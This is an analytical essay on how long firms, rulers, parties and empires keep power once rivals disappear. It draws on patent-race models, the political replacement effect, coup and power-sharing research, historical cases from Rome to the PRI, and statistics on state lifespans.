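In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum modeled a race between an incumbent and a challenger to invent a new technology. Spending more on research raises a firm's chance of succeeding in the next short period, but never guarantees it. She also assumed that the new technology was "drastic", meaning so much better that the old one can't compete with it.

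In a one-period version, the incumbent earns 100 now, and the invention is worth 150. Let *q* be the chance that the challenger makes the discovery if the incumbent does not. Without the discovery, the incumbent would keep its 100 with probability 1 − *q* and otherwise earn nothing, so making the discovery first gains it 150 − 100(1 − *q*), or 50 + 100*q*. The challenger has no existing profit to lose, so the discovery is worth the full 150 to it. The two firms have equally strong incentives to invest only if the challenger is sure to succeed (*q* = 1). Otherwise the challenger's incentive is stronger.

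Reinganum (1984) concluded in a later reply to Gilbert and Newbery, *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, that the incumbent will win the patent less than half the time, and that persistent monopoly is much less of a worry than they had suggested. In 1985 she extended the model to a series of inventions, each making the previous one worthless. The incumbent again invests less than any single challenger. With one challenger, its chance of winning each round is therefore below one half, and its chance of surviving five rounds is below 1 in 32. With four challengers, its chance of surviving five rounds is below 1 in 3,125.

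These odds depend on the inventions being drastic. Gilbert reports that when the old technology remains a fairly close substitute for the new one, it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the entrant. So a monopolist is relatively safe from small improvements but exposed to large ones, which is roughly what local stability means.

In Reinganum's model, past research also does nothing to improve a firm's present chances, so no firm can build up a lead. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). If a firm is certain to make the discovery once its total research passes some threshold, even a small head start can be enough to win, because the firm behind knows that the leader can always stay in front and gives up. When discovery depends more on luck, the firm behind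 can catch up. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski that Gilbert describes, leaders sometimes rely on what they already know and do less research, while followers work harder. How much past research helps a firm later is also one of the main uncertainties about competition between AI developers.

How long an incumbent stays on top can be a misleading measure of entrenchment. Etro shows in *Innovation by Leaders* that an incumbent invests more than any outsider if anyone is free to join the patent race and the incumbent can commit to its research budget beforehand. A leader may therefore last for decades because competition is open, and constant turnover may be a sign of hidden barriers.

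### Rulers who block new technology

A monopolist who neglects a new technology loses some profit. A ruler who adopts one may lose office. Railways and factories make new people rich, draw workers into cities and weaken landlords' hold on their tenants. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, call the resulting fear the political replacement effect. (The two economists later shared a Nobel prize with Simon Johnson for research whose central claim, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), is that political institutions fundamentally shape the wealth of nations.)

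In their model, a ruler takes revenue from the economy and chooses whether to let in a new technology. The technology would make the country, and therefore the ruler, richer, but it may also erode the advantages that protect an incumbent. The ruler therefore weighs a larger income against a smaller chance of staying in power. The figures below are invented but follow the model's logic. Revenue is 100 without the technology and 120 with it.

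| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power if the ruler blocks | Chance if the ruler adopts | Expected revenue if the ruler blocks | Expected revenue if the ruler adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong political competition | 20% | 30% | 20 | 36 |
| Little competition, but insecure | 90% | 60% | 90 | 72 |
| Firmly entrenched | 99% | 98% | 99 | 118 |
| Insecure, with a strong foreign enemy | 60% | 60% | 60 | 72 |

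Under strong competition, people soon throw out a ruler who keeps them poor, so blocking change is riskier than allowing it. A firmly entrenched ruler has little to fear from change and allows it for the extra money. Only a ruler in between, with few open rivals but enough hidden ones to worry about, blocks it. A foreign threat can lead that ruler to allow change, because a backward country may lose a war and its ruler may then lose power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's full model, elites likewise rarely block change when competition is strong or when they are highly entrenched, and outside threats reduce blocking.

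They also find that elites are more likely to block a technology when holding office is worth more. Suppose a fairly safe ruler has a 95% chance of keeping power without the technology and an 85% chance with it. On the revenues above, the ruler can expect 95 without the technology and 102 with it, and so adopts it. If the ruler also controls an oilfield that brings in 200 either way, the expected revenue is 285 without the technology and 272 with it, so the ruler blocks it.

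Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Britain and Germany industrialised in the nineteenth century while the landed elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary held industry back. In their account, British and German aristocrats were entrenched enough to expect to keep their political power. Russia's rulers changed course on railways after losing the Crimean War, the same war that helped persuade the Swedish parliament. The cases fit the model, but there are only a handful, and it is hard to judge how entrenched an elite was without looking at whether it went on to allow industry.

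If the model is right, the end of foreign rivalry would lead insecure rulers to block technology that they now let in, which agrees with Milner and Solstad's finding about concentrated power. It would make little difference to a ruler who was already secure at home. The model assumes that new technology weakens the incumbent. If a technology made the incumbent safer, all four rulers in the table would want it.

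### Losing the vote but keeping control

Elites sometimes lose formal power to others through revolution or reform. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) explain how this can leave the economic order much as it was. They distinguish de jure power, which comes from laws and offices, from de facto power, which comes from money, weapons and organisation. An elite that loses some of its de jure power has a reason to acquire more de facto power.

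Suppose that a small group of landowners wants rules that keep wages low. Let *S* be what they spend in total on bribes, lobbying and hired force, *φ* the influence that each unit of spending buys, and *η* the advantage that citizens get from having the vote. The landowners' net power is

*x* = *φS* − *η*

and the higher it is, the likelier they are to get their rules. Each landowner keeps contributing until another unit of spending would cost him more than it adds to his expected income. This happens at a particular value of *x*, and *η* has no bearing on which value it is. If democracy raises *η* by 10 and each unit of spending buys 2 units of influence, the landowners spend 5 more and *x* goes back to where it was. The citizens have the vote, wages are still low, and the landowners have a bigger bill. Acemoglu and Robinson call this a captured democracy.

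As with Olson's lobbies, a small group can do this more easily than a large one. Each of twenty landowners gets a twentieth of the benefit from lower wages, while each of a million labourers would get only a millionth of the benefit from higher ones.

The offset is complete only because the model adds the two kinds of power together. If democracy also makes bribery and violence harder, so that *φ* falls, the landowners buy less influence and part of the reform's effect remains. If *η* is very large, the cost of cancelling it may exceed everything they stand to gain, and they give up. Land reform would instead take away the wealth that pays for *S*.

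The main historical case in Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas* is the American South, whose economic order outlived a dramatic change in its political institutions. The Civil War ended slavery, and black men gained the vote soon afterwards. Planters who had kept their land then used violence, poll taxes and laws that tied workers to their employers to restore a low-wage plantation economy, and black men had largely lost the vote by about 1900. This order lasted until the middle of the twentieth century. Cotton-picking machines and the departure of millions of workers for the North helped to end it, as did federal courts and laws. Challengers in the South thus had outside help that the local elite couldn't match. Under a world government, challengers to a similar elite would have such help only if the central government chose to provide it.

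Anyone estimating an exit rate from changes of political regime would count the South as having left its old order in the 1860s.

### How an autocrat becomes irremovable

Most autocrats begin with allies who could remove them. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the political scientist Milan Svolik models how some escape this position. In the model, a dictator shares power with a ruling coalition but can use his position to take more than his share. No court will punish him, so his allies can only threaten a coup.

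Suppose that honest power-sharing is worth 70 to a dictator's allies, and that serving him after he has taken everything is worth 20. A successful coup is worth 100 and a failed one is worth nothing. At the start, a coup would succeed 60% of the time, so attempting one is worth 60 on average. The allies would therefore rather share power than rebel, but would rather rebel than serve. As long as the dictator believes this, he has a reason to keep sharing power.

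The dictator's allies can't see exactly what he is doing. When he sacks an interior minister, he may be removing a thief or an obstacle to his power. If the allies rebelled at every suspicious dismissal, they would often risk their lives over nothing, so they let some go. Each power grab they let pass makes a future coup less likely to succeed. Once the chance of success falls below 20%, the allies are better off in servitude than attempting a coup, so they can no longer credibly threaten one. Svolik calls a dictator "contested" while his allies can still threaten him and "established" once they can't.

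On this account, the risk of a coup falls the longer a dictator has been in office, which would explain why some last for months and others for decades. But a falling risk doesn't prove that dictators gain power over time. If some start out strong and others weak, coups will remove the weak ones early, and the average risk will fall even if no dictator gains power.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counts 303 postwar autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, or about 68%, in coups. Popular uprisings and public pressure to democratise account for about a fifth, and foreign intervention for about 5%. The count leaves out dictators who died naturally or stepped down under the rules, but Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules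 or established conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence.

These cases are leaders losing power, and many of the coups changed little beyond replacing one general with another. Foreigners also played a larger role than the 5% suggests, since some coups followed lost wars or had a foreign government's backing. Even so, dictators evidently have much more to fear from their own colleagues than from invading armies.

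A dictator can also become more secure while his regime becomes less so. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that dictators set up parties, councils and parliaments that limit their own power because these bodies make the regime more stable. When ministers meet regularly and see the same accounts, they can more easily tell a power grab from an innocent decision, so they are less likely to launch a coup over a misunderstanding, and the dictator is less likely to provoke one. An established dictator no longer needs these bodies and often lets them weaken. He is then very hard to remove, but when he dies, there may be nobody with the standing to take over.

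### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler who fears an uprising or an invasion needs an army, but an army strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. They usually conclude that rulers must choose between an army that can fight and an army they can trust.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this reasoning is flawed. A serious foreign threat can make an army more reliable, because officers who take over the state also take over its enemies. Suppose that officers get 30 for staying loyal, and that a coup has an even chance of winning them a state worth 100. Without a foreign enemy, the coup is worth 50, so they rebel. Now suppose there is an enemy. A loyal army would hold it off 80% of the time, but an army that has just fought its own government would do so only 40% of the time.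 Loyalty is then worth 24 (80% of 30) and the coup 20 (40% of 50), so the officers stay loyal.

In an erratum to the article, McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that fit this. One found that coups are less likely during wars, and the other found that they are less likely even during international crises. These findings are some support, but a ruler who suspects his generals may also avoid wars, which would produce the same pattern.

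By this argument, a hegemon's officers lose one reason to hold together when there is no foreign enemy, and a coup becomes more attractive. But the ruler no longer needs an army that can win wars, so he can shrink it, split it up or pay it more. In the example, he is safe if he pays more than 50 or lowers the odds of a successful coup below 30%. Whether losing foreign enemies makes him safer depends mostly on how much force he still needs against his own people.

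Rulers often guard against coups by dividing their armed forces. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist interviewed in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who balance the regular military with presidential guards, militarised police and other forces outside its command. These forces have to act together to remove the ruler, and none can be sure what the others will do. Dividing them also means they could end up fighting one another.

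Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also bring down a ruler by declining to suppress an uprising, as Tunisia's did in 2011. Competent armies have less reason to save a ruler, because they often survive intact under whoever comes next. A ruler with no outside rivals would not need a force that can defeat other armies, but he would still need people willing to act against a crowd.

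Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, observe that regimes founded in rebellion are typically extremely durable. Rebel leaders had to delegate to their commanders to win, and after years of fighting together, each side believes the other's promises to share power. But that trust is between particular people, and their successors, who did not fight together, have to manage without it or replace it.

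### Outside rivals, inside rivals and the need for cooperation

Outside rivals matter most where insiders have already failed to remove a ruler. Saddam Hussein had made himself almost impossible for his colleagues to remove, and he fell only when an American-led coalition invaded in 2003. An established autocrat with no outside rivals would face little threat from either group. Even if foreign intervention accounts for only one irregular exit in twenty and insiders for two in three, the combined effect on his regime's hazard rate could be much larger than either figure suggests.

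The two changes also affect performance differently. An insecure ruler who loses his foreign enemies has a strong reason to start blocking new technology. A ruler who has also got rid of his internal rivals is like the firmly entrenched elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and can let technology in without endangering his position. Arrow's replacement effect suggests that he would do so slowly. This points to a regime that is most backward while its ruler is still insecure and that advances slowly afterward, which weakens the argument that an unchallenged regime must stagnate until it breaks down.

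Rulers find it much harder to get rid of inside rivals than outside ones, because they need most of the people who could replace them. The monopolist's patent keeps a challenger out only if judges and police enforce it, the planters needed sheriffs and armed men, and the established autocrat is safe only as long as his guards obey him. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) open their review of research on power-sharing by saying that no dictator is inherently secure in office. They say the central idea of recent work is that dictators need to share power to keep the support of people beyond the inner circle.

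How much this dependence shortens a regime's life depends on how it is arranged. Suppose that a ruler relies on five groups (say the army, the police, the party, the civil service and the tax collectors), and that each has a 1% chance of turning against him in a given year. If any one of them can bring him down, his risk of falling is about 4.9% a year, and the regime lasts around twenty years on average. If he can survive as long as three of the five stay loyal, and they decide independently, the risk drops to about 0.001% a year. That is a tenth of the 0.01% at which a regime has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. So in principle, an incumbent who depends entirely on other people could still hold power almost permanently.

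In practice people don't decide independently. Officers watch one another, as in the game where a plot by a tenth of the army fails and a plot by a third succeeds, and a single event can unsettle all five groups at once. The most predictable such event is the ruler's death. If power changes hands every 25 years, a regime must survive forty handovers to last a thousand years. Even if each handover had a 90% chance of going smoothly and nothing else could threaten the regime, its chance of lasting that long would be about 1.5%. An incumbent can lower these risks by making it harder for the groups to coordinate, or by relying on fewer of them. Automated soldiers and officials would help with both, provided they didn't turn against the incumbent together.

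## What happened to states and ruling parties that ran out of rivals?

No state has been without outside rivals, but several have gone for generations without one that could replace them. The best-known cases differ considerably in which rivals they still had.

| Order | Rivals that had gone | Rivals that remained | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic after 146 BCE | Carthage, Macedon, the Greek leagues | Distant kingdoms and tribes, Rome's own generals | About 120 years | Civil wars between generals |
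| Roman Empire in the west | Every other Mediterranean state | Persia, Germanic peoples | About 500 years | Invasion and civil war |
| Qing China | The steppe powers, from the 1750s | Russia, later European and Japanese navies | 268 years | Revolution, after foreign defeats and a huge civil war |
| Tokugawa Japan | Other claimants to rule, nearly all foreigners | Beaten lords who kept their lands | 265 years | Revolt by two domains, after an American fleet arrived |
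| Mexico's ruling party | Revolutionary armies, strong opposition parties | Ambitious insiders, small parties | 71 years | Economic crisis, a split and a lost election |
| American primacy since 1991 | The Soviet Union | China, Russia | 35 years so far | Scholars dispute whether it has ended |

Insiders did most of the actual overthrowing, but outsiders had often weakened the incumbent first.

### Rome after Carthage

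Rome defeated the kingdom of Macedon in 168 BCE and destroyed both Carthage and Corinth in 146 BCE. The historian Sallust, writing about a century later, thought that fear of a strong enemy had made the republic's leaders behave, and that once it was gone they fought one another over money and office. The dates fit his account. A group of senators and their followers clubbed the reformer Tiberius Gracchus to death in 133 BCE, Sulla marched a Roman army on Rome in 88 BCE, and civil wars kept breaking out until Octavian, later the emperor Augustus, won the last of them in 30 BCE.

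Victory removed Rome's fear of Carthage, but it also brought in slaves and plunder on a huge scale, gave generals command of distant armies for years at a time, and made soldiers rely on their general rather than the state for land. Any of these changes might have wrecked the republic even if Carthage had survived.

The civil wars closed the highest office to competition, but the state survived and kept growing. One-man rule then lasted about 500 years in the west, though individual rulers were insecure. In 2019, the engineer Joseph Saleh applied methods for studying mechanical failure to Roman emperors and found that 62% of the 69 rulers from Augustus to Theodosius died violently. Few of them died in battle against foreigners. The risk was especially high in the first year and rose again after about twelve years.

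In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) point out that even Rome, the standard example of one empire dominating everything around it, always had neighbours it did not control, from the Picts in Scotland to the Parthian Empire in the east. They also describe how an empire can create new rivals at its edges. As it takes over the borderlands, the tribes beyond come under pressure and form states of their own, partly by copying the empire.

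Challengers to Rome formed along the Rhine and Danube, where small Germanic tribes had merged into large confederations by the third century. At about the same time, a more aggressive dynasty replaced the Parthians in Persia. Between 235 and 284, Rome went through more than twenty emperors and temporarily lost Gaul and much of the east to breakaway rulers. Aurelian recovered both in the 270s, so the empire could withstand quite large shocks, but its western half did not survive the fifth century. A worldwide order would have no borderlands where such challengers could form.

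### Unified China and divided Europe

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel asks why nothing like the Roman Empire ever returned to Europe. At its height, Rome ruled about four in five Europeans, a share that no later conqueror held for long. In China, someone always rebuilt the empire after it broke up. The Sui did so in 589, after more than three and a half centuries of mostly divided rule, and the Song in the late tenth century.

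Scheidel thinks that Europe's failure to reunite made modern economic growth possible, because its rulers had to compete and anyone turned away by one ruler could try another. Columbus, the usual example, eventually got money from the Spanish crown after the king of Portugal refused to pay for his voyage. When the Ming court stopped sending out its great fleets after 1433, China had no other court that could send them.

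That argument is about performance. Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng deal more directly with survival in "Unified China and Divided Europe" (2018). They argue that China faced one severe threat from one direction, the nomads of the northern steppe, and that a single large state could best defend against it. Europe faced several smaller threats from different sides, which a single army based in one place would have handled poorly. They compared how often nomads attacked with the number of regimes in China, and found that the pattern fitted their theory.

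In their model, a unified empire does not have to arm against several neighbours at once, so it can tax lightly in peacetime, and its population grows faster. But it relies on a single defence. An invader who broke through could take the whole of China, as the Mongols had by 1279 and the Manchus did after 1644, whereas an invader of Europe had to defeat one kingdom after another.

If Ko, Koyama and Sng are right, the threat from the steppe held the Chinese empire together, even though steppe invasions repeatedly destroyed it. If so, China's repeated reunification is poor evidence about an empire with no rivals, because it may have depended on a dangerous rival.

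The Qing, the Manchu dynasty that ruled China from 1644, come closer to the case in question. In the 1750s their armies destroyed the Zunghars, the last independent power on the steppe. Peter Perdue argues in *China Marches West* (2005) that the long campaigns had pushed Qing officials to supply and govern distant regions better, and that this pressure ended when the Zunghars were gone. Over the next century China's population roughly doubled while its army decayed. From 1796 the government needed about eight years to put down a rebellion by a religious sect, and British warships later defeated Qing forces easily in the first Opium War (1839–1842).

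Even then the dynasty lasted another seventy years and survived the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed at least twenty million people. The Qing record therefore supports the claim that an incumbent without rivals falls behind, but offers little evidence that it soon collapses from within. No one knows how long the Qing could have lasted with no Europeans or Japanese to defeat them.

### Japan behind closed borders

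Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in 1600, became shogun (military ruler) of Japan in 1603, and in 1615 destroyed the last family that could claim his place. More than two hundred regional lords kept their domains and soldiers, but the shoguns made them spend alternate years in the capital and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The shoguns expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined the Dutch, the only Europeans still allowed to trade, to a small island at Nagasaki.

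Portuguese traders introduced guns to Japan in 1543, and by 1600 Japanese armies were using them on a scale that few in Europe could match. After the wars ended, the shoguns required gunmakers to have licences, and samurai went back to swords. Forethought's paper on lock-in, citing Jared Diamond, describes an isolated Japan that almost completely suppressed the use of guns.

Historians have since qualified this. Lords kept large stocks of guns in their armouries, and villagers used guns against wild boar. But Japanese guns more or less stopped improving, and in 1850 most were still matchlocks that a soldier of 1600 would have recognised. This is roughly what Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts for a ruler who has few open rivals, worries about hidden ones and faces no foreign threat.

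In July 1853 four American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry entered the bay below the capital, and the government could not drive them off. Forethought notes that the government now had a reason to re-equip with firearms, but also had to sign treaties that made it look weak. Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains whose lords had been on the losing side in 1600, bought foreign weapons and overthrew the government in 1868.

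Before Perry arrived in 1853, the shogunate had survived several terrible famines, thousands of peasant protests and the reign of a four-year-old shogun. The lords defeated in 1600 had kept their land and resented the regime for two and a half centuries, but had been unable to act against it. The regime lasted fifteen years after Perry's arrival. Japan is the closest historical example of a sealed society, and it suggests that such a society can survive a great deal of bad luck and bad government. However, the shogunate's finances were already poor by the 1840s, so it might have fallen later even if Perry had not come.

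### A party without an opposition

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) was founded under another name in 1929 and held Mexico's presidency until 2000, winning regular elections in which it usually let opponents stand. It had no strong competitor at home, and no foreign government seriously tried to remove it, even though it never closed the country as the shoguns had.

The PRI handled succession unusually well. No president could serve a second term, and each in effect chose the next one, so an ambitious minister had a decent chance of becoming president by waiting. Beatriz Magaloni argues in *Voting for Autocracy* (2006) that the PRI wanted enormous majorities, even when it was certain to win, to convince its own politicians that they had no future outside the party.

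Waiting was attractive only while the party had plenty to give out. In *Why Dominant Parties Lose* (2007), Kenneth Greene traces much of its advantage to jobs and money from state-owned firms, which numbered over a thousand in 1982. A debt crisis that year led the government to sell most of them over the following decade. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the son of a former president, led a group out of the party and ran against it in 1988. Officials stopped reporting results for a long time during the count, blamed a computer failure, and then declared the PRI the winner. After further reforms put an independent body in charge of elections, the party lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

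High American interest rates and a falling oil price helped cause the debt crisis, so the PRI's decline had some foreign causes. But the crisis would have hurt the party in much the same way even if no rival state had wanted it to fall. Mexico is therefore better evidence than Japan or China that an incumbent can lose its hold on power without an outside challenger. The PRI's leaders also had less reason to fight to the end than most dictators do, because few of them stood to lose their lives or fortunes. The party won back the presidency in 2012.

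### The United States after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, many scholars of international relations expected other powers to unite against the United States soon. William Wohlforth disagreed in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999), arguing that American primacy was both peaceful and durable. The United States led in military, economic and technological power all at once, and by a larger margin than any leading state in modern history, so no likely alliance could match it. It also had an ocean on either side, while China, Russia, Japan and Germany all had strong neighbours who would be alarmed before the United States was if any of them armed itself to challenge American power. Wohlforth thought that, with sensible American policy, the new order might last as long as the Cold War had, until the mid-2030s.

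Wohlforth was largely right about alliances, since no great-power alliance formed against the United States in the years that followed. In 2007, Kaufman and colleagues described a debate over whether other states were using milder means to restrain American policy, known as "soft balancing". Critics replied that this was ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name.

The main challenge came from China's growth. At market exchange rates, its economy was about a ninth the size of America's in 1999 and nearly two thirds in 2024. In a 2023 essay, "The Myth of Multipolarity", Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks accepted that the American lead had shrunk but maintained that the world still had only one superpower. Others think it now has two.

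For most of this period the United States traded with China, educated its scientists and supported its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, rather than trying to keep it poor. American primacy was therefore never a fully entrenched equilibrium, because the United States had a large lead but did not put up most of the barriers that could have protected it. The erosion of that primacy is evidence that an unprotected lead can disappear in a generation, but it provides little evidence about how long a lead would last if the leader tried to protect it.

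### How often does one power win?

The expectation that other states would unite against the United States came from balance-of-power theory. In its standard version, no state comes to dominate a system of many states, because the others see the danger and combine to stop it. Scholars had based the theory mainly on the history of modern Europe. Kaufman and colleagues tested it on eight cases from elsewhere or earlier, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states, ancient India, China's Warring States and the Americas before and after Columbus. They report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

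States may fail to combine against a rising power for several reasons. Each would like somebody else to bear the burden of resisting. A frightened neighbour may decide that submitting early is safer than fighting, and a greedy one may join the strongest power for a share of the winnings. It's often unclear which state is the real danger, so a king who allies with a distant power against a nearby one may end up helping the eventual conqueror. The rising power can encourage these divisions by offering each opponent a separate deal, as the kingdom of Qin did with the other Warring States before it conquered them one by one.

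*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva review essay on four books about the theory, also concludes that the evidence refutes at least its stronger versions.

The count of hegemonies depends on a fairly loose standard, though. Kaufman and colleagues class a system as hierarchical when one state dominates most of it, even if strong powers remain outside. They define hegemony as control over other states' foreign policy, which can stop well short of ruling them. They also deliberately left out modern Europe, so their cases can show that domination is common but not that it is the usual result everywhere.

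These findings concern entry into an order dominated by one power, and many such orders ended quickly. Assyria was near its greatest extent around 640 BCE, and by 609 BCE the Babylonians and Medes had destroyed it. Qin unified China in 221 BCE and collapsed in rebellion within fifteen years. Alexander's generals divided his empire soon after he died. Lists of societies that ran out of rivals tend to leave out cases like these because an order that lasts fifteen years doesn't look settled. Reasoning only from long-lived cases like Rome and the Tokugawa therefore leads to overestimates of how long domination lasts.

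### Do states grow safer as they age?

MacAskill suggests that a powerful government might reach "lock-in escape velocity", which would require its risk of collapse in any given year to fall as it ages. Several researchers have looked for this pattern in large samples of past states, and none found it.

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that 41 empires from 3000 BCE to 600 CE lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution, which implies that an empire's risk of ending in any given year was the same whether it had lasted 20 years or 200.

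Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their average lifespan was 298 years and the median was 210. If an empire's risk of ending stays constant as it ages, the median should be about 69% of the average, or 207 years, which is very close to the observed figure. A formal test also found no significant departure from constant risk. Ciliberti notes that this does not prove the risk is constant. The test can miss moderate changes in risk, and because he took the average from the same data, the fit looks slightly better than it is.

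An average life of 298 years means an empire has about a 0.34% chance of ending each year. At that rate, 3.5% of empires, or about six out of 168, should last a thousand years, and Ciliberti lists five that did. For an empire to have a 90% chance of lasting that long, its yearly chance of ending would have to be more than thirty times lower.

The five are the Pandyan dynasty of south India, Elam in what is now Iran, the Roman Empire, the Byzantine Empire and the Republic of Venice. Only Rome came close to running out of rivals. The other four spent most of their history beside rivals of comparable strength, so a state doesn't need to be free of rivals to last a long time.

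Ciliberti also tracked the empires' size by counting how many modern countries each one covered. Those that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they fell. Longer-lived empires shrank over roughly the last fifth of their existence but were still large at the end. He infers that invasions, climate crises or other rare external shocks probably ended most large empires. That inference is weak, because the number of countries an empire covered doesn't measure discontent within it, and Kuran's model of hidden discontent also predicts collapse without warning.

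His explanation of the constant hazard matters more here. Even if a state learns from experience, its rivals are learning too, so it may never gain on them. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. If this explains why states have not grown safer with age, the constant hazard depends on having rivals, and a state without any might well grow safer with time.

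Marten Scheffer and colleagues found a different pattern in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). According to a summary on the website Resilience, they studied 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, and checked the result on 291 polities from a separate database. In both sets, the risk of ending rose over the first two centuries and then levelled off at a high rate. States therefore age much more gently than humans, whose risk of death doubles every six or seven years, and a few states can still become very old.

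Scheffer and colleagues take the rise as a sign that something wears down a state's resilience over about two hundred years. One of them, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on conditions inside the society. The rise is the best statistical support for the view that regimes decay from within, but it does not identify the cause. Growing lobbies, crowded elites and rivals that have had time to catch up could all produce it.

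Both parts of the curve could also be partly artificial. States that lasted only a few years left fewer records, and if some of them are missing from the databases, young states will look safer than they were. The levelling off could occur because fragile states fall early and sturdier ones remain, the same sorting that makes dictators' falling risk of a coup hard to interpret.

None of these studies separates foreign causes from domestic ones, so we can't tell from them how much of the hazard would remain without rivals. A simulation of agrarian states in Europe, Asia and Africa, *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, does separate them. In its main runs, growing neighbours annexed 70% of states, and the other 30% fell to internal crises that began when there were too few elite positions to go round. If the same split applied to Ciliberti's figure,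 the hazard without annexation would be about 0.1% a year, and the average empire would last around a thousand years.

A state conquered by a neighbour after fifty years has no time to develop an internal crisis, but without that neighbour it would face one later. In the simulation, the largest empires had hardly any rivals capable of invading them, yet all of them collapsed from within and did not last especially long. The first states lasted about 500 years before the crisis. Their successors lasted about 200, because they started with larger populations and ran out of elite positions sooner.

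But the simulation assumes the elite-crowding mechanism Turchin proposed and applies it to every state, so it can't confirm that real empires fell this way. It does show that if such a mechanism exists, removing outside rivals extends a regime's life much less than simple subtraction suggests.

### Regimes that destroyed their domestic rivals

The records are far better for modern regimes. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) compared authoritarian regimes that came out of violent social revolution with all other authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. Revolutionary regimes, such as those of the Soviet Union, China, Cuba and Vietnam, averaged nearly 40 years in power, against 15 for the others, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*. Two of the researchers, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, write that revolutionary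 regimes broke down at barely a fifth of the yearly rate of other authoritarian regimes, in a passage quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Why Social Revolutions Produce Durable Authoritarianism* (2022).

Revolutionary regimes had a fifth of the hazard of ordinary ones but lasted less than three times as long, probably because many were still standing when the data ended, so their average so far understates how long they will last. If the ordinary regimes' 15 years correspond to a yearly hazard of about 6.7%, a fifth of that is 1.3%, which, if constant, gives an average life of 75 years. The chance of a regime lasting a thousand years would still be under one in 500,000.

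Lachapelle and colleagues explain this longevity by what happens just after the revolution. The new rulers attack powerful interests at home and abroad, and foreign governments or domestic armies try to crush them. To survive, the rulers build a disciplined party and a loyal army and secret police, and they destroy anyone else who could organise resistance, such as landowners, churches or the old officer corps. Decades later, when the economy fails or a policy ends in disaster, no organised group is left to exploit it. China's communists stayed in power through a famine that killed tens of millions, and Cuba's did so after losing the Soviet aid their economy depended on.

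Wealth does not seem to be a rival explanation. In their supplementary tables, Lachapelle and colleagues report almost no correlation between revolutionary origins and income (−0.01), economic growth (−0.06) or oil and gas (0.01). Revolutionary origins did correlate with party rule (0.35), as one would expect if revolutions produce strong parties.

The sample includes only regimes that won power and held it at least briefly. The wars that revolutionary regimes provoked hardened some of them but destroyed others. The Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919 lasted 133 days, and Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge less than four years after they took Phnom Penh.

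The finding therefore doesn't fully support either side of the argument about rivals. It is good evidence that a regime lasts longer if it destroys every domestic group that could replace it. But these regimes were cohesive enough to do so because they had fought dangerous enemies, and a regime that became dominant without such a fight might never develop that cohesion. The data can't separate the effect of destroying domestic rivals from the effect of facing hostile foreign powers, because nearly all the long-lived revolutionary regimes had done both.

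### When is it still the same regime?

Every lifespan in these studies depends on when a researcher decided that the state began and ended. Luke Kemp built the database from which Scheffer and colleagues drew their 324 states. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes a list of more than 440 states over about five thousand years. Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources from a population in a given territory and impose rules on it by force. He roughly dates a state's beginning and end to when its form, function or sovereignty changed significantly.

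"Significantly" has no numerical threshold. Kemp followed the dates that experts generally accept, and the experts often do not explain their standards. A recorded ending can be the ruin of a whole society, Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. He thinks the most urgent improvement is a better way of coding continuity, and he would also like to separate genuine collapses from changes of elite.

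He left out thirty polities because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. These included Elam and the Venetian Empire, yet Elam and the Republic of Venice are among Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires. In Ciliberti's data, each Chinese dynasty is also a separate empire, but Rome and Byzantium are not divided by dynasty, although both changed dynasties many times. Choices like these have a modest effect on the average lifespan but a large effect on the few very long ones, which are the most relevant to whether an order could last a thousand years.

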